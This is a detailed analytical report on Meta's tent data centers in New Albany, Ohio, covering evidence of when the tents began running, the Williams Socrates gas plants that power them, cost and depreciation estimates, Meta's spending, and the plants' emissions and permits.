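None of these signs shows whether a machine is switched on, so Epoch AI used infrared drone video that a company called RAAD recorded on August 31. In the video, the roof vents of four southern tents glowed. Infrared cameras detect heat from surfaces, so working turbines look bright too. From the same video, Epoch AI estimated that turbines with a combined nameplate capacity of 138.8 megawatts were running at the plant next door.

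These two observations are consistent with each other. Four tents out of six is 67%, and 138.8 megawatts is 69% of the plant's 200-megawatt rating. Three tents would be 50% and five would be 83%, so 138.8 megawatts fits four working tents better than three or five.

The match is less exact than the two percentages make it look, because it depends on which capacity figure is used. Williams promised to deliver 200 megawatts, but the plant's 15 turbines add up to about 246 megawatts by Cleanview's figures. The 138.8 megawatts is only 56% of that total, which is closer to three tents than to four. The 200-megawatt figure is still the better comparison, because Williams sized the plant's promised output for six tents and keeps the extra turbines as spares.

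The 138.8 megawatts is also the capacity of the running turbines, and their actual output may have been lower. If six tents share 200 megawatts equally, four at full power would need about 133 megawatts. That would leave less than 6 megawatts to spare, and the failure of almost any turbine would remove more than twice that. The plant's batteries and piston engines could make up the shortfall, but an operator starting up a new isolated plant might well run more turbines than the load requires, in which case the tents were using less than full power.

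Heat from a roof doesn't show what is producing it, either. Before a data center opens, engineers often test its power and cooling with load banks, large electric heaters that imitate servers. A tent full of them would look much like a tent full of working chips. A half-filled tent might also look bright. The video is good evidence that four tents had power and were giving off a lot of heat on one day, but weaker evidence that all their chips were training models.

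Epoch AI's record has no observations of the southern tents between May 18 and August 31, so they could have started at any time in those 15 weeks. They more likely started in July or August than in May, because the power plant was still unfinished in the May image.

### Did Meta start the tents in 2025 or 2026?

Thomas wrote in the Cleanview newsletter that Meta started building five tents of about 125,000 square feet "between April and June of 2026, according to city permits". He almost certainly meant 2025.

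The evidence is in the city's own construction list, in the City of New Albany's *Community Development Department Monthly Report June 2025* (2025). It includes these Meta projects, all at 1500 Beech Road:

| City's name | Floor area (sq ft) | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Meta LCO 3 | 125,996 | March 2025 |
| Meta NLH9S | 104,280 | April 2025 |
| Meta NLH1 | 138,000 | April 2025 |
| Meta NLH2 | 125,996 | June 2025 |
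| Meta NLH3 | 125,996 | June 2025 |
| Meta NLH5 | 125,996 | June 2025 |

The five NLH buildings average about 124,000 square feet, and their start dates run from April to June. Their number, size and start months match what Thomas wrote, exactly one year earlier. The city doesn't call them tents, but Meta's ordinary halls on the same list are more than twice as large.

Other evidence rules out 2026 as the year the first tents went up. Meta confirmed the tents in July 2025, according to Fast Company Middle East, and Data Centre Magazine described them in its January 2026 issue.

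Thomas probably got the year wrong. Meta did put up more northern tents in the spring of 2026, and the permits could have been for those, but work on them had begun by March 12, before the April start that Thomas gave. A tent that Meta started in June 2026 also could hardly have been standing on June 4, when Thomas wrote that all five were built.

Tom's Hardware counted three months from April to June, but with the year corrected, the span is up to 14 months. The headline figure is wrong for the five tents the article describes, though it happens to be roughly right for the shells of the later northern tents.

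The city's start dates may not be the days when work began. The City of New Albany's report for May 2025 records a pre-construction meeting for the NLH site that month, although two of the buildings have April start dates. NLH1 is missing from the May list but appears in June with an April start date. The dates could come from permit paperwork, in which case Meta may have broken ground a month or two later.

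Permits caused no serious delay at this stage. City engineers commented on the NLH site plan within four days in both May and June, compared with a standard of 18 days. The City of New Albany's report for August 2025 still lists all five NLH buildings as under construction, about four months after the earliest start dates.

LCO 3 may be a sixth tent. It has exactly the same floor area as three of the NLH buildings, which suggests that they share a design. If so, the city's list would match the six tents in the southern group and the six that Futurism counted. But the five NLH buildings could also be the first five northern tents, since Meta was clearing land for those by June 1, 2025. The list doesn't show which group they belong to, so the comparison with ordinary buildings below includes both possibilities.

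### Were the tents waiting for electricity?

The northern tents were built while their gas plant was under construction, and the southern ones probably were for part of the time. Williams started work on the Socrates South plant in June 2025 and on Socrates North in September. At the northern plant, Meta finished clearing the land in the last quarter of 2025, according to Cleanview. Foundation work began that same quarter, and mechanical and electrical work began in early 2026. By then, Meta had put roofs on the first five northern tents.

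Williams (2026) reported in its second-quarter results on August 3, 2026, that it had finished the first phase of Socrates on time and within budget. It expected to finish the second in the fourth quarter. The first phase is probably Socrates South, because drone video from August 19 showed three small diesel generators but no turbines running at Socrates North.

Williams reported its third-quarter results on November 2. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Williams Companies Beats Q3 2026 Revenue by 10%, Eyes Upper EBITDA Range* (2026) reports that Chad Zamarin, Williams's chief executive, described Socrates as fully online ahead of schedule. It also lists new income from power generation among the reasons for higher revenue that quarter. That fits the drone evidence that Williams was supplying power by August.

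Whether Socrates North started "ahead of schedule" depends on which schedule Zamarin meant. In May 2026, Cleanview gave the third quarter as the target for both plants. Socrates North wasn't running on September 8, so to meet that target it had to start within the next three weeks. Other documents that Epoch AI consulted gave "late 2026" or November, and in August Williams itself had said the fourth quarter. The plant was early by those later targets but may have been slightly late by the original one.

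Williams took about 14 months to build each plant, counting from the start of construction to the announcement that it was finished. That was quick compared with a new grid connection, which might have taken years, but it was several times as long as Meta needed for a tent's shell. So Meta could have put up the first northern tents months later without delaying the day they started working.

How long the finished tents stood idle is less certain. Ten northern tents looked complete in satellite images on May 5, and four months later, on September 8, none had power from Socrates North. But satellite images don't show the inside of the tents, and crews may have spent much of that time installing racks and cables.

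A QTS hall nearby, an ordinary building, had its roof by June 1, 2025, and was running by January 18, 2026, which suggests that the indoor work takes roughly seven and a half months. At that pace, the first northern tent to get a roof would have been ready around the beginning of June 2026, at least three months before it got power. The other four in that group got their roofs later, perhaps as late as mid-January, and might not have been ready until September. On this estimate, some of the northern tents waited months for power and others hardly waited at all. Prefabricated equipment should have shortened the indoor work, which would make the waits longer.

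In the south, two tents were still cold four weeks after Williams finished the first phase. Epoch AI expected them to start when both plants were fully operational, which implies they were short of power. But if the first phase included all of Socrates South, the plant could already supply 200 megawatts, enough for six tents, and the two cold tents probably still needed equipment or testing.

In July 2025, Patel and colleagues described the early tents as running on grid power from the campus's own substations. That is hard to reconcile with the later images, since Epoch AI found none of the 18 tents running before the summer of 2026. Patel and colleagues may have been describing Meta's plan at the time. Meta kept looking for grid power, and in late 2025 it sought to use an idle AEP Ohio substation meant for a delayed Intel chip factory, according to Bhattarai's *Meta Is Building Data Centers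 in Tents*, an article for the land data company LandGate.

By November 2, 12 tents had enough generating capacity next door, but that doesn't prove they were all working. At the beginning of October, Epoch AI projected that the remaining eight would be running by November 30. The four tents in the August video are still the only ones with direct evidence of use.

### Were the tents faster than ordinary buildings?

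The tents took roughly a quarter to a half less time to start working than five ordinary buildings that are also part of Prometheus, based on the city's start dates and Epoch AI's operating dates. Two of the buildings belong to Meta, and the other three belong to Vantage, which leases data centers. Epoch AI doesn't use the city's names for the buildings, but the owners match, and so does the spacing of about three months between the Vantage buildings.

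| Building | City's start date | Running | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta hall 1 | September 2023 | By October 2025 | 25 |
| Meta hall 2 | September 2023 | By January 2026 | 25 to 28 |
| Vantage 1 | October 2024 | January 2027 (projected) | 27 |
| Vantage 2 | January 2025 | April 2027 (projected) | 27 |
| Vantage 3 | March 2025 | July 2027 (projected) | 28 |
| NLH tents, if they are southern | April to June 2025 | First four by August 2026 | 14 to 16 |
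| NLH tents, if they are northern | April to June 2025 | November 2026 (projected) | 17 to 19 |

If the NLH tents are in the southern group, the first four took between half and two-thirds as long as an ordinary building, so Thomas's claim that the tents halved the build time is close but a little generous. If they are in the northern group, the first four took between three-fifths and three-quarters as long. The southern tents could have started running before the August 31 video, which would mean they took less time than estimated here.

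The tents' speed advantage is larger when measured from land clearing instead of the city's dates. Epoch AI saw clearing for Meta's two ordinary halls in April 2022, about three and a half years before the first of them was running. It saw clearing for the first northern tents in June 2025 and projected that they would be running 18 months later, which is well under half as long. But Meta may have left the cleared land empty for a while, so the city's dates are probably a fairer starting point.

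The tents are smaller as well. Epoch AI estimates that each Vantage building will supply about 64 megawatts of IT power, the same as about two and a half tents. A developer can finish a small building sooner than a large one even with the same materials and methods. But Meta built many tents at once. The first 12 would together supply about 308 megawatts, more than the three Vantage buildings combined, before the first Vantage building opened.

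### Why might six tents wait until 2028?

Each group of six tents depends on its own gas plant. Socrates South supplies the southern group, and Socrates North supplies the first six tents in the north. The last six are meant to use a third plant, Socrates the Younger, which Williams plans to bring into service in the second half of 2028. Epoch AI therefore estimates that those tents will start working in July 2028. They already looked complete in August 2026, so they could stand unused for almost two years.

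Epoch AI calls this a conservative estimate, and there is good reason to think Meta hopes to use the new northern tents sooner. Williams announced the 2028 date on February 10, 2026, according to Argus Media's *Williams to supply gas, power to meet Ohio demand* (2026), and Epoch AI first saw work on the tents a month later. Meta probably knew when the plant would be ready, and it can put up a shell in about three months, so it had no need to start two years early.

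Meta might have been counting on another source of power in the meantime. The two finished Socrates plants can each produce about 58 megawatts more than they are committed to supply. Together that is enough for three tents, but using it would leave the other 12 tents with no spare generators. Meta could also get more power from the grid or bring in temporary turbines. It hasn't announced any of these.

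Sources disagree about the size of Socrates the Younger. Argus Media reports 340 megawatts under a ten-year agreement, while Epoch AI gives a maximum output of 250 megawatts. The higher figure may count every generator, including spares, while the lower one may be the most that the plant will deliver. This is plausible because the ratio between the figures, 1.36, is close to the 1.38 at each of the first two plants, which have 276 megawatts of generators and a rating of 200. But Williams may also have changed the design.

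Both figures are more than six tents should need. At 33 megawatts each, the tents would use about 200 megawatts at full power, leaving at least 50 megawatts spare. Meta could be planning to put newer chips that use more power in these tents, or to supply other buildings from the same plant.

### Does Meta have tents anywhere else?

Meta also plans to use tents in Gallatin, Tennessee, about 30 miles northeast of Nashville. In October 2025 it received planning permission to expand its existing campus there with fabric structures, according to Bhattarai, who cites the trade publication Data Center Dynamics. Bhattarai doesn't say how many tents Meta plans, and wrongly calls the Tennessee project Prometheus.

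Gallatin is unlikely to have private gas plants like New Albany's. Bhattarai says tents make sense there because the campus already has a grid connection. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility that has been relatively quick to connect large users, serves the area. The existing connection may not have enough spare capacity for a large group of tents, but none of the accounts of Gallatin mentions turbines. The headline's combination of tents and on-site turbines therefore seems to apply only to Ohio.

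There is also no sign that the Tennessee tents are working. Cleanview lists a planned fifth building at Gallatin with 40 megawatts of capacity and 135,000 square feet of floor space, and expects it to open in 2027. The listing doesn't call it a tent, but its area is close to the 138,000 square feet of the largest NLH building, and its power per square foot is only about 10% higher than that of the New Albany tents. If it is one of the Gallatin tents, at least 14 months will have passed between planning permission and opening, even though the campus already has a grid connection. That would suggest that waiting for a gas plant isn't the only reason a tent takes more than a year.

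The three tent sites in the June reports may include New Albany twice. Thomas wrote that the Tennessee project brought "the total count of tent data centers to three". New Albany has two areas of tents, each with its own power plant, and Gallatin would be the third. Tom's Hardware took him to mean two sites outside New Albany, "including one in Tennessee", but didn't name the other. If Thomas was counting the Ohio areas separately, Meta's tents were in two states in mid-2026, and only those in Ohio were known to be standing.

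With 18 tents in New Albany and an unknown number planned for Gallatin, Meta may be approaching two dozen. Thomas's "dozens" was therefore a smaller exaggeration than it first seemed from the number of sites.

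## Was the speed worth the money?

A tent full of working servers costs about $1 billion, and the frame and fabric make up only about 1% of that. Leaving the equipment idle for a month costs roughly as much as paying extra for fairly expensive private power for a year. So if Meta already had the chips, paying more for gas power to start sooner was probably a good decision. It's much harder to tell whether Meta should have bought so many chips.

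### What does a tent cost?

Epoch AI's estimate of the capital cost of the whole Prometheus site rose from $13.9 billion in May 2026 to $17.8 billion at the end of August, by which time the first four tents were running. The additional $3.9 billion bought 103 megawatts of IT power and 117,000 H100-equivalents, or about $975 million for 26 megawatts and 29,000 H100-equivalents per tent.

These figures can't show whether a tent is cheaper than an ordinary building. Epoch AI's estimates come to about $38 million per megawatt of IT power at every date, whether the new capacity was in tents, leased halls or Meta's permanent buildings. Epoch AI seems to apply one standard cost to all of them, so its estimates wouldn't reflect any money Meta saved on walls or diesel generators.

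At Cleanview's price per chip, the GPUs in a tent would cost about $800 million. ConstructConnect puts Meta's planned campus in Indiana at $10 billion for 1,000 megawatts, or $10 million per megawatt. That is far too little to include the chips, so it is a reasonable but rough guide to the cost of everything else. At that rate, everything in a tent except the servers would cost $260 million to $330 million, leaving at least $650 million of the total for the servers.

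| Part of the cost | Estimate per tent | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and network equipment | $650 million to $800 million | 67% to 82% |
| Cooling, electrical equipment and site work | $160 million to $310 million | 17% to 32% |
| Frame and fabric | $12.5 million | 1% |

The last row uses a shell cost of $100 per square foot, which is probably too high for a frame and fabric alone. The exact price hardly matters, because the shell would have to cost $780 per square foot to reach a tenth of the total.

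Electricity is a running cost, so it isn't in the table. A tent that draws 33 megawatts all year uses about 289,000 megawatt-hours (one megawatt for one hour each). At $100 per megawatt-hour, a round number chosen for illustration, that would cost $29 million a year, or about $145 million over five years. Power would therefore cost much more than the shell, but still far less than the chips.

Meta's own forecast also shows how much equipment affects the cost. In its first-quarter results, Meta (2026) raised its expected capital spending for 2026 by $10 billion, citing mainly higher component prices and, to a lesser extent, additional data center costs. That increase would buy 800 shells at $12.5 million each.

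### What does a month of delay cost?

Chips lose value as they age, partly because newer ones do more work with the same electricity. Accountants allow for this by spreading the purchase price over the equipment's expected life. If Meta writes off a $975 million tent evenly over five years, its value falls by about $16 million a month, whether or not the servers are in use.

If private gas power costs $50 more per megawatt-hour than grid power, the premium for one tent would be about $14.5 million a year. Starting the tent a month earlier would more than cover that.

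But a year is too short for a fair comparison, because Meta signed a ten-year contract. Over ten years the premium would be about $145 million per tent, which is what the equipment loses in nine months. The table shows how many months of delay the gas plant would have to prevent to justify the premium, under different assumptions.

| Equipment written off over | $25 premium | $50 premium | $100 premium |
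|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 4 months | 7 months | 14 months |
| 5 years | 4 months | 9 months | 18 months |
| 6 years | 5 months | 11 months | 21 months |

These estimates assume that each tent always runs at full power, which probably overstates the premium. They also assume that the cooling and electrical equipment loses value as fast as the chips, which overstates the loss. If only the $800 million of chips loses value this quickly, the loss falls to about $13 million a month, and the nine-month figure in the middle of the table rises to 11 months.

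Meta might have waited even longer than 21 months for grid power, since customers who signed up under AEP Ohio's new tariff could expect service by 2030. On these assumptions, the gas plants are easily worth the premium.

However, the loss arises only if Meta has already bought the chips. A company that knows it won't have power until 2030 can buy its chips later, when the same money will probably buy much more computing. Meanwhile, the $975 million would earn about $49 million a year at 5% interest, more than three times the assumed premium for private power. For chips that Meta hadn't yet bought, starting early makes sense only if having the computing sooner is worth more than what Meta would gain by waiting.

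If a tent's 29,000 H100-equivalents run constantly, they provide about 21 million hours of computing a month. Meta would need to get about 76 cents of value from each hour to cover the write-off, and another 11 cents to cover electricity at $100 per megawatt-hour. The $50 premium for private power accounts for less than 6 of those 87 cents, so it has only a small effect on whether a tent makes money. The price Meta can get for computing has a much larger effect, because every extra dollar per hour is worth $21 million a month per tent.

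The same reasoning applies to the six northern tents that were waiting for Socrates North. If Meta had already filled them with chips, the wait cost it about $98 million a month. If they were empty, the wait cost roughly $600,000 a month, because the six shells together would be worth about $75 million and would lose that value over ten years. Putting up a shell early is a cheap way to be ready for power, as long as the servers arrive later.

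Meta could also have sent some of the chips to other buildings until the tents were ready. That would have reduced the loss, but only if those buildings had spare power and cooling.

### What is Williams spending on Socrates?

In November 2025, Williams raised its planned investment in the Socrates project by about $400 million, to $2 billion, and described the change as an expansion of the project's scope (Williams, 2025). When it reported in August 2026 that the first phase was within budget, it may have meant the larger budget. Some later coverage still gives the old figure of $1.6 billion, including *Williams Grows Legacy Pipeline Business and New Power Initiative* (Levin, 2026).

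The plants cost $2 billion and supply 12 tents, which works out to about $167 million per tent, or roughly a sixth of what a fully equipped tent costs. Williams built the plants and will recover its investment by selling the electricity, so Meta pays for them over time instead of up front.

According to Levin, Meta has a ten-year fixed-price agreement to buy 440 megawatts, slightly more than the 400 megawatts in Williams's public leaflet. Levin doesn't give the price, but the $2 billion investment gives some idea of it. Running constantly at 400 megawatts, the plants would deliver about 3.5 million megawatt-hours a year. To recover the investment in ten years, Williams would have to charge about $57 per megawatt-hour before gas, staff and maintenance costs. Adding a return of 6.35% a year would raise that figure to about $79.

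The premium over grid power should be lower than this, because grid prices also include the cost of power stations and lines. Williams might also accept a lower price if it expects Meta to renew, since the plants could run for much longer than ten years. A premium of $50 therefore seems reasonable, and $100 is probably too high.

The 6.35% figure comes from a financing deal that Williams executives described in the company's *2Q 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). The investment firm Blackstone and its partners committed $5.34 billion to a joint venture covering five power projects. Of that, $4.4 billion pays for 49% of the projects' expected construction spending, and about $900 million is an extra payment to Williams. Those numbers imply that the five projects will cost about $9 billion, of which Socrates accounts for 22%. Williams still operates the plants and makes the key decisions, and it can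 buy out the investors starting in 2033.

The 6.35% is the most Williams will have to pay for the investors' money. Williams's own expected return is presumably higher, or it would gain little by building the plants. John Porter, the company's chief financial officer, said the deal improves the ratio of cash received to money invested by about 56% during the projects' first contract terms. That figure measures the financing's effect on all five projects together, so it can't be used to work out how profitable Socrates would have been without the deal.

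### Who loses if gas gets expensive or Meta needs less power?

A fixed electricity price protects Meta from rising gas prices only if it covers the cost of the gas. In some power contracts, the plant's owner buys the fuel and charges a set amount for each megawatt-hour. In others, the customer pays for the fuel and also pays the owner a fixed fee to keep the plant available. Levin's description, a "fixed-price power purchase agreement", sounds more like a price that includes gas, but the article doesn't specify who pays for the gas.

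The difference matters much more to Williams than to Meta. American buyers usually pay for gas by the million British thermal units (BTU), a measure of energy. At the efficiency of the Titan 250, the plants need about 8.8 million BTU for each megawatt-hour. If the price of gas rose by $3 per million BTU, running both plants at a combined 400 megawatts would cost about $92 million more a year. If Williams had to pay that itself, it would lose nearly half of the $200 million a year it needs to recover its investment within ten years.

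Meta could easily cope with the same increase. It would add about $7.6 million a year to the cost of running a tent, which is about how much value the equipment loses in two weeks. Williams has a gas-trading business and could limit its risk by agreeing on prices in advance.

A fixed price doesn't guarantee that Meta will buy a fixed amount of electricity. If the contract makes Meta pay for capacity whether or not it uses it, Meta bears the risk of a fall in its demand for ten years, but if Meta pays only for the electricity it takes, Williams bears much of that risk. The Blackstone deal suggests that Meta has to pay for most of the capacity even if it doesn't use it, because investors would be unlikely to accept a return capped at 6.35% if one customer could stop paying whenever it needed less power.

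After the first ten years, the risk shifts to Williams and its investors. Without a grid connection, Williams can't simply sell the electricity to someone else if Meta leaves. It could apply for a connection, find another user nearby, or move the machines. Moving them is more realistic than moving a large power station, since many of the turbines came in transportable modules. If turbines are still scarce in 2036, Williams might get a good price for them.

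If Meta no longer needed the computing, its equipment would be a bigger problem than its electricity contract. The equipment in the 12 tents would cost nearly $12 billion, about six times as much as both gas plants. Meta could use the chips elsewhere or rent them out, but they might not be worth much if demand had fallen across the industry.

### How much is Meta spending?

Meta's capital spending reached $34.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $19.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). At that rate, Meta spends the price of a fully equipped tent every two and a half days. It expects to spend $135 billion to $145 billion in all of 2026, after raising the lower end from $130 billion. Filling all 18 New Albany tents would cost about $17.6 billion, or an eighth of the midpoint of that range.

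Meta now spends more cash than its business brings in. Its free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending, was minus $2.1 billion in the third quarter, down from $10.6 billion a year earlier. To keep paying for AI, Meta said it would move investment away from its virtual reality business and create a new class of stock.

Operating profit also fell, by 37% to $13 billion, mainly because of a $10 billion settlement over young people's safety. Gerut reports that without the settlement it would have been $22.9 billion, up from $20.5 billion a year earlier. That higher figure may make the AI investment look more affordable than it is, because Meta spreads the cost of its equipment over several years. Most of the cost of servers bought in 2026 will reduce profits in later years.

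The capital spending figure probably leaves out some of the cost of Meta's expansion too. Williams is paying to build Socrates, for example, and in July Meta announced a venture with the investment firm BlackRock to develop a one-gigawatt data center in El Paso, Texas. Partners like these let Meta build more without providing all the money itself, but it still has to pay them for years afterwards.

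### Will Meta use the capacity or sell it?

On July 1, 2026, Bloomberg reported that Meta was developing a cloud business to sell its excess computing capacity, according to The News International's *Meta to launch Cloud business to monetize excess AI computing power* (2026). The plans could still change. Eight days later, Dina reported in *Zuckerberg* (2026) that Meta's chief executive had confirmed the company was exploring the idea.

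In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), on July 29, executives described a shortage of computing, although the word "excess" suggests that Meta had bought more than it needed. Susan Li, the chief financial officer, said Meta still had many profitable uses for more computing, even in its existing business. A JP Morgan analyst asked why Meta was considering selling capacity while buying it from other companies. Zuckerberg replied that there was "nowhere near enough compute for all the demand", and that Meta was getting many offers for its capacity at well above what it had paid.

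Even if Meta was short of computing capacity, it could make money by selling some to outsiders who would pay more than its own projects would earn. But Zuckerberg didn't want to sell too much, because he thought Meta could earn higher margins from AI models and services than from renting out the machines. He said it would be "foolish" to sell all the capacity for a quick profit. A substantial amount was going to training models, and he listed Meta's apps, advertising, AI assistants and business services among the other uses.

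The offers are evidence that Meta's early investment had gained value by July 2026. They are weaker evidence about the tents, because Zuckerberg didn't say how large the offers were or which data centers they were for. The offers also may not lead to sales, and customers who need a very reliable service might not want to rent a tent without diesel backup.

### What could make the early start worthwhile?

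A 1% increase in Meta's advertising revenue would roughly cover the cost of the equipment in the first 12 tents. Writing off that equipment over five years would cost about $585 million a quarter, and Meta's advertising revenue was $59.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Li said that new AI models for understanding users, combined with other improvements, had raised clicks on Facebook ads by 8.3%. Clicks don't translate directly into revenue, and Meta didn't attribute the gain to Prometheus, but the gain makes a 1% increase in revenue seem achievable.

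Zuckerberg also gave a reason to hurry. Meta has to invest in data centers long before they open, he said, and "You obviously are not getting value out of them until they're online." Li thought computing capacity was worth more in the near term than later. If she's right, opening a tent a year early gives Meta an extra year of computing when it is especially valuable. A better building planned for 2028 might open after the shortage had ended.

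Competition is another argument for the spending. In October 2025, Zuckerberg told analysts, "We want to make sure we're not underinvesting", according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025). If Meta's models fall behind, it could lose users and advertisers to rivals, which could cost it much more than some underused servers. The argument is reasonable but hard to test, and it could justify almost any amount of spending. It is also a stronger argument for the whole program than for the tents, which are only a small part of it.

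By October 2026, Zuckerberg was saying "Our investments are paying off" (Meta, 2026). Meta's revenue had risen 26% in a year, so its main business was growing fast. But costs had risen 68%, partly because of the settlement, and company-wide revenue can't show what the tents contributed.

### What could make it a mistake?

If Meta had to replace its flimsy buildings, the expense would matter little financially. A new shell would cost $12.5 million, about as much as leaving the equipment idle for three weeks. Meta could also replace the shell when it was changing the chips anyway, so the work would cause little extra downtime.

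A more serious objection is that Meta sped up the wrong part of the project. The power plants took so much longer to build than the tents that permanent metal buildings, like Crusoe's in Texas, might also have been ready in time. The tents may therefore have given Meta almost no financial benefit in New Albany.

The investor Michael Burry, known for predicting the 2008 housing crash, objected to Meta's whole strategy. In January 2026, Meta announced a new organization called Meta Compute, and Zuckerberg said Meta planned to build tens of gigawatts by 2030. Burry responded "Watch ROIC crash", according to *Why Meta is positioning itself as an AI infrastructure giant* (Goldman, 2026). ROIC is return on invested capital, the profit a company earns for each dollar invested in the business. Meta used to make very large profits without owning much expensive equipment. Burry worried that it would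 become more like an electric utility, which has to invest heavily to earn a modest return.

Investors have been unsure too. Meta's shares fell sharply in October 2025 when it announced higher spending for 2026. They rose more than 10% on the report that it might sell computing capacity, which suggests that many investors had doubted Meta could use it all profitably. Melissa Otto, a research head at S&P Global, wrote in October 2026 that investors still wanted to know how the spending would produce returns for shareholders.

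Other companies are also building quickly, which could end the shortage that makes Meta's capacity valuable. Otto expected capital spending on technology infrastructure to rise from $790 billion in 2026 to $1.2 trillion in 2027, according to Gerut. If supply catches up with demand, the price of computing will fall, and chips that Meta bought at the height of the shortage will earn less than it hoped.

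Meta has planned for some of this uncertainty. Li said that for 2028 and beyond, it is securing land and power first and deciding on chips and other expensive equipment later. That would be a sensible way to handle the last six tents in New Albany, which may not have power until 2028, because empty shells would cost Meta little if it changed its mind.

Meta has much less flexibility with the chips already running. At a conference in October 2025, Dan Rabinovitsj, a Meta vice president who works on AI hardware, dismissed talk of a bubble and predicted that demand would last "for at least the next couple of years", according to Fierce Network's *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics* (2025). He also said Meta was using tents to deploy faster. But the first tents didn't start until the summer of 2026, when only a little over a year of those two years was left. Meta will need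 about five years to write off the chips, and its contract for the gas power lasts ten years.

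## What do the gas plants emit, and who can object?

Running at 200 megawatts all year, each Socrates plant would emit roughly 900,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide, about as much as 200,000 cars. It would also emit perhaps 100 tons each of several pollutants that harm health. Anyone can comment on a new gas plant in Ohio, but the state decides, and it approved both Socrates plants within six months of the first public meeting about them.

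### What comes out of the exhaust?

Natural gas is mostly methane, which turns into carbon dioxide and water vapor when it burns completely. In the hottest parts of the flame, nitrogen and oxygen from the air combine into nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. Where the flame is too cool or short of air, some fuel burns only partway and leaves carbon monoxide and formaldehyde, a carcinogen. Burning gas also produces fine particles, less than 2.5 micrometers across. These can trigger heart and asthma attacks, according to *The Power Behind AI* (Bird, Bernhardt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Environmental Integrity Project, an advocacy group.

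Piston engines usually release more formaldehyde and unburned methane than turbines do for the same amount of fuel, because the flame doesn't reach some of the gas in the narrow gaps around each piston. Socrates has 15 of these engines at each plant, though they provide only about a tenth of its capacity.

Operators can remove much of this pollution by passing the exhaust over catalysts, materials that speed up a chemical reaction without being used up. They spray in ammonia, which reacts with nitrogen oxides on the surface of one catalyst to form nitrogen and water. A different catalyst makes carbon monoxide, formaldehyde and unburned fuel react with leftover oxygen. Neither system removes carbon dioxide. ADEM (2026), Alabama's environmental regulator, describes both systems in its review of a new 454-megawatt turbine.

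### How much carbon dioxide?

A small gas turbine burns about 9,500 BTU of gas for each kilowatt-hour of electricity. At that rate, a plant producing 200 megawatts burns 1,900 million BTU an hour. Each million BTU releases about 53 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so the plant emits about 101 metric tons an hour, or 880,000 a year.

The real figure is probably a little higher. Solar Turbines rates the Titan 250 at about 8,800 BTU, but turbine makers normally leave out the heat that escapes in the exhaust's water vapor. Gas suppliers and regulators include it, which raises the figure to about 9,700. Most of the other turbines at Socrates are smaller models, which tend to be less efficient.

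The draft air permit for Socrates the Younger, Meta's third plant, would allow 1,825,295 tons of greenhouse gases a year, according to *Tell the Ohio EPA* (2026), an appeal by Save Ohio Parks, a campaign group that opposes the plant. American permits use short tons, which are about 9% lighter than metric tons. If all 340 megawatts of the plant's generators ran all year, they would burn about 10,500 BTU of gas per kilowatt-hour to emit that much. The permit total helps explain why sources disagree about the plant's size. If the plant had only 250 megawatts of generators, they would have to burn more than 14,000 BTU per kilowatt-hour, which is implausibly wasteful.

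| Type of plant, producing 200 MW | BTU per kilowatt-hour | Million BTU per hour | Metric tons of carbon dioxide per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small turbines, round figure | 9,500 | 1,900 | 880,000 |
| Titan 250, including heat in water vapor | 9,700 | 1,940 | 900,000 |
| Rate implied by the Socrates the Younger permit | 10,500 | 2,100 | 980,000 |
| Combined-cycle plant | 6,500 | 1,300 | 600,000 |

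A combined-cycle plant would emit about a third less because it reuses exhaust heat. Bird and colleagues want governments to require this kind of efficient equipment for data centers. But combined-cycle plants take longer to build and are usually much bigger. One in Lordstown, Ohio, listed in EPA's *Clean Energy Future*, can produce 962 megawatts, almost five times what a Socrates plant delivers. Williams and Meta chose small turbines to save time, accepting roughly 300,000 extra metric tons of carbon dioxide a year from each plant.

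These estimates assume that Meta always uses all 200 megawatts, so actual emissions will be lower when it uses less. They also leave out methane that leaks from wells and pipelines before the gas reaches New Albany.

### What do the permits allow?

The table shows annual figures for the two newer Williams plants in the same area. The figures for Neo, a proposed 500-megawatt plant, come from *Tell the Ohio Power Siting Board* (Becker, 2026), another appeal to opponents. The last column is an estimate, not a permit limit. Its figures are a fifth lower than those for Socrates the Younger because each of the first two plants is rated at 200 megawatts instead of 250.

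| Short tons per year | Socrates the Younger | Neo | Each earlier Socrates plant (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases | 1,825,295 | 3,471,813 | 1.5 million |
| Nitrogen oxides | 148 | 243 | 120 |
| Carbon monoxide | 186 | 245 | 150 |
| Sulfur dioxide | 147 | 189 | 120 |
| Particles | 104 | 197 | 80 |
| Volatile organic compounds | 101 | 173 | 80 |

The estimate is rough, especially for carbon monoxide and volatile organic compounds (a group that includes formaldehyde), because each earlier plant has 15 piston engines and Socrates the Younger will have only four. The greenhouse gas figure is much higher than 900,000 metric tons because air permits generally assume that every machine, including the spares, runs at its maximum all year.

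Save Ohio Parks objects that the Ohio Environmental Protection Agency (Ohio EPA) excused Socrates the Younger from using "Best Available Technology", a legal standard for pollution control. According to the draft permit, the plant is exempt because each of its 24 machines emits less than 10 tons of each regulated pollutant a year. The group replies that the whole plant emits 10 to 18 times that much. The objection is reasonable because people nearby will breathe the exhaust from all 24 machines.

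Despite the exemption, Williams almost certainly plans to install catalysts to treat the exhaust. The permit's figures come to less than 0.01 pounds of nitrogen oxides per million BTU of gas, and a modern small turbine without a catalyst typically emits three to ten times as much. In its leaflet about the first two plants, Williams promises "best-in-class emission controls technology" but doesn't name the equipment. The group has a better case on carbon dioxide, which catalysts can't reduce.

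Neo's figures for nitrogen oxides and carbon monoxide are just below 250 tons, the level at which a simple-cycle plant normally needs a stricter federal review. Bird and colleagues accuse some companies of manipulating the permit process to avoid the toughest requirements. Neo's figures don't prove that Williams did this, because a developer can legally accept a limit below 250 tons and keep to it. But Neo and Socrates the Younger, which have the same owner, would together emit 391 tons of nitrogen oxides. Regulators can treat plants under common control as a single source if they are close enough together, so opponents have good reason to ask whether these two qualify.

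Ohio EPA considers the plants' combined effect on air quality. It adds each new plant to a computer model that already includes the earlier ones and compares the result with federal limits, according to *Proposed Project*, the City of New Albany's question-and-answer page about the gas plants. The model only predicts pollution, so residents have also asked for more monitors to measure it. Ohio EPA already has one at New Albany High School.

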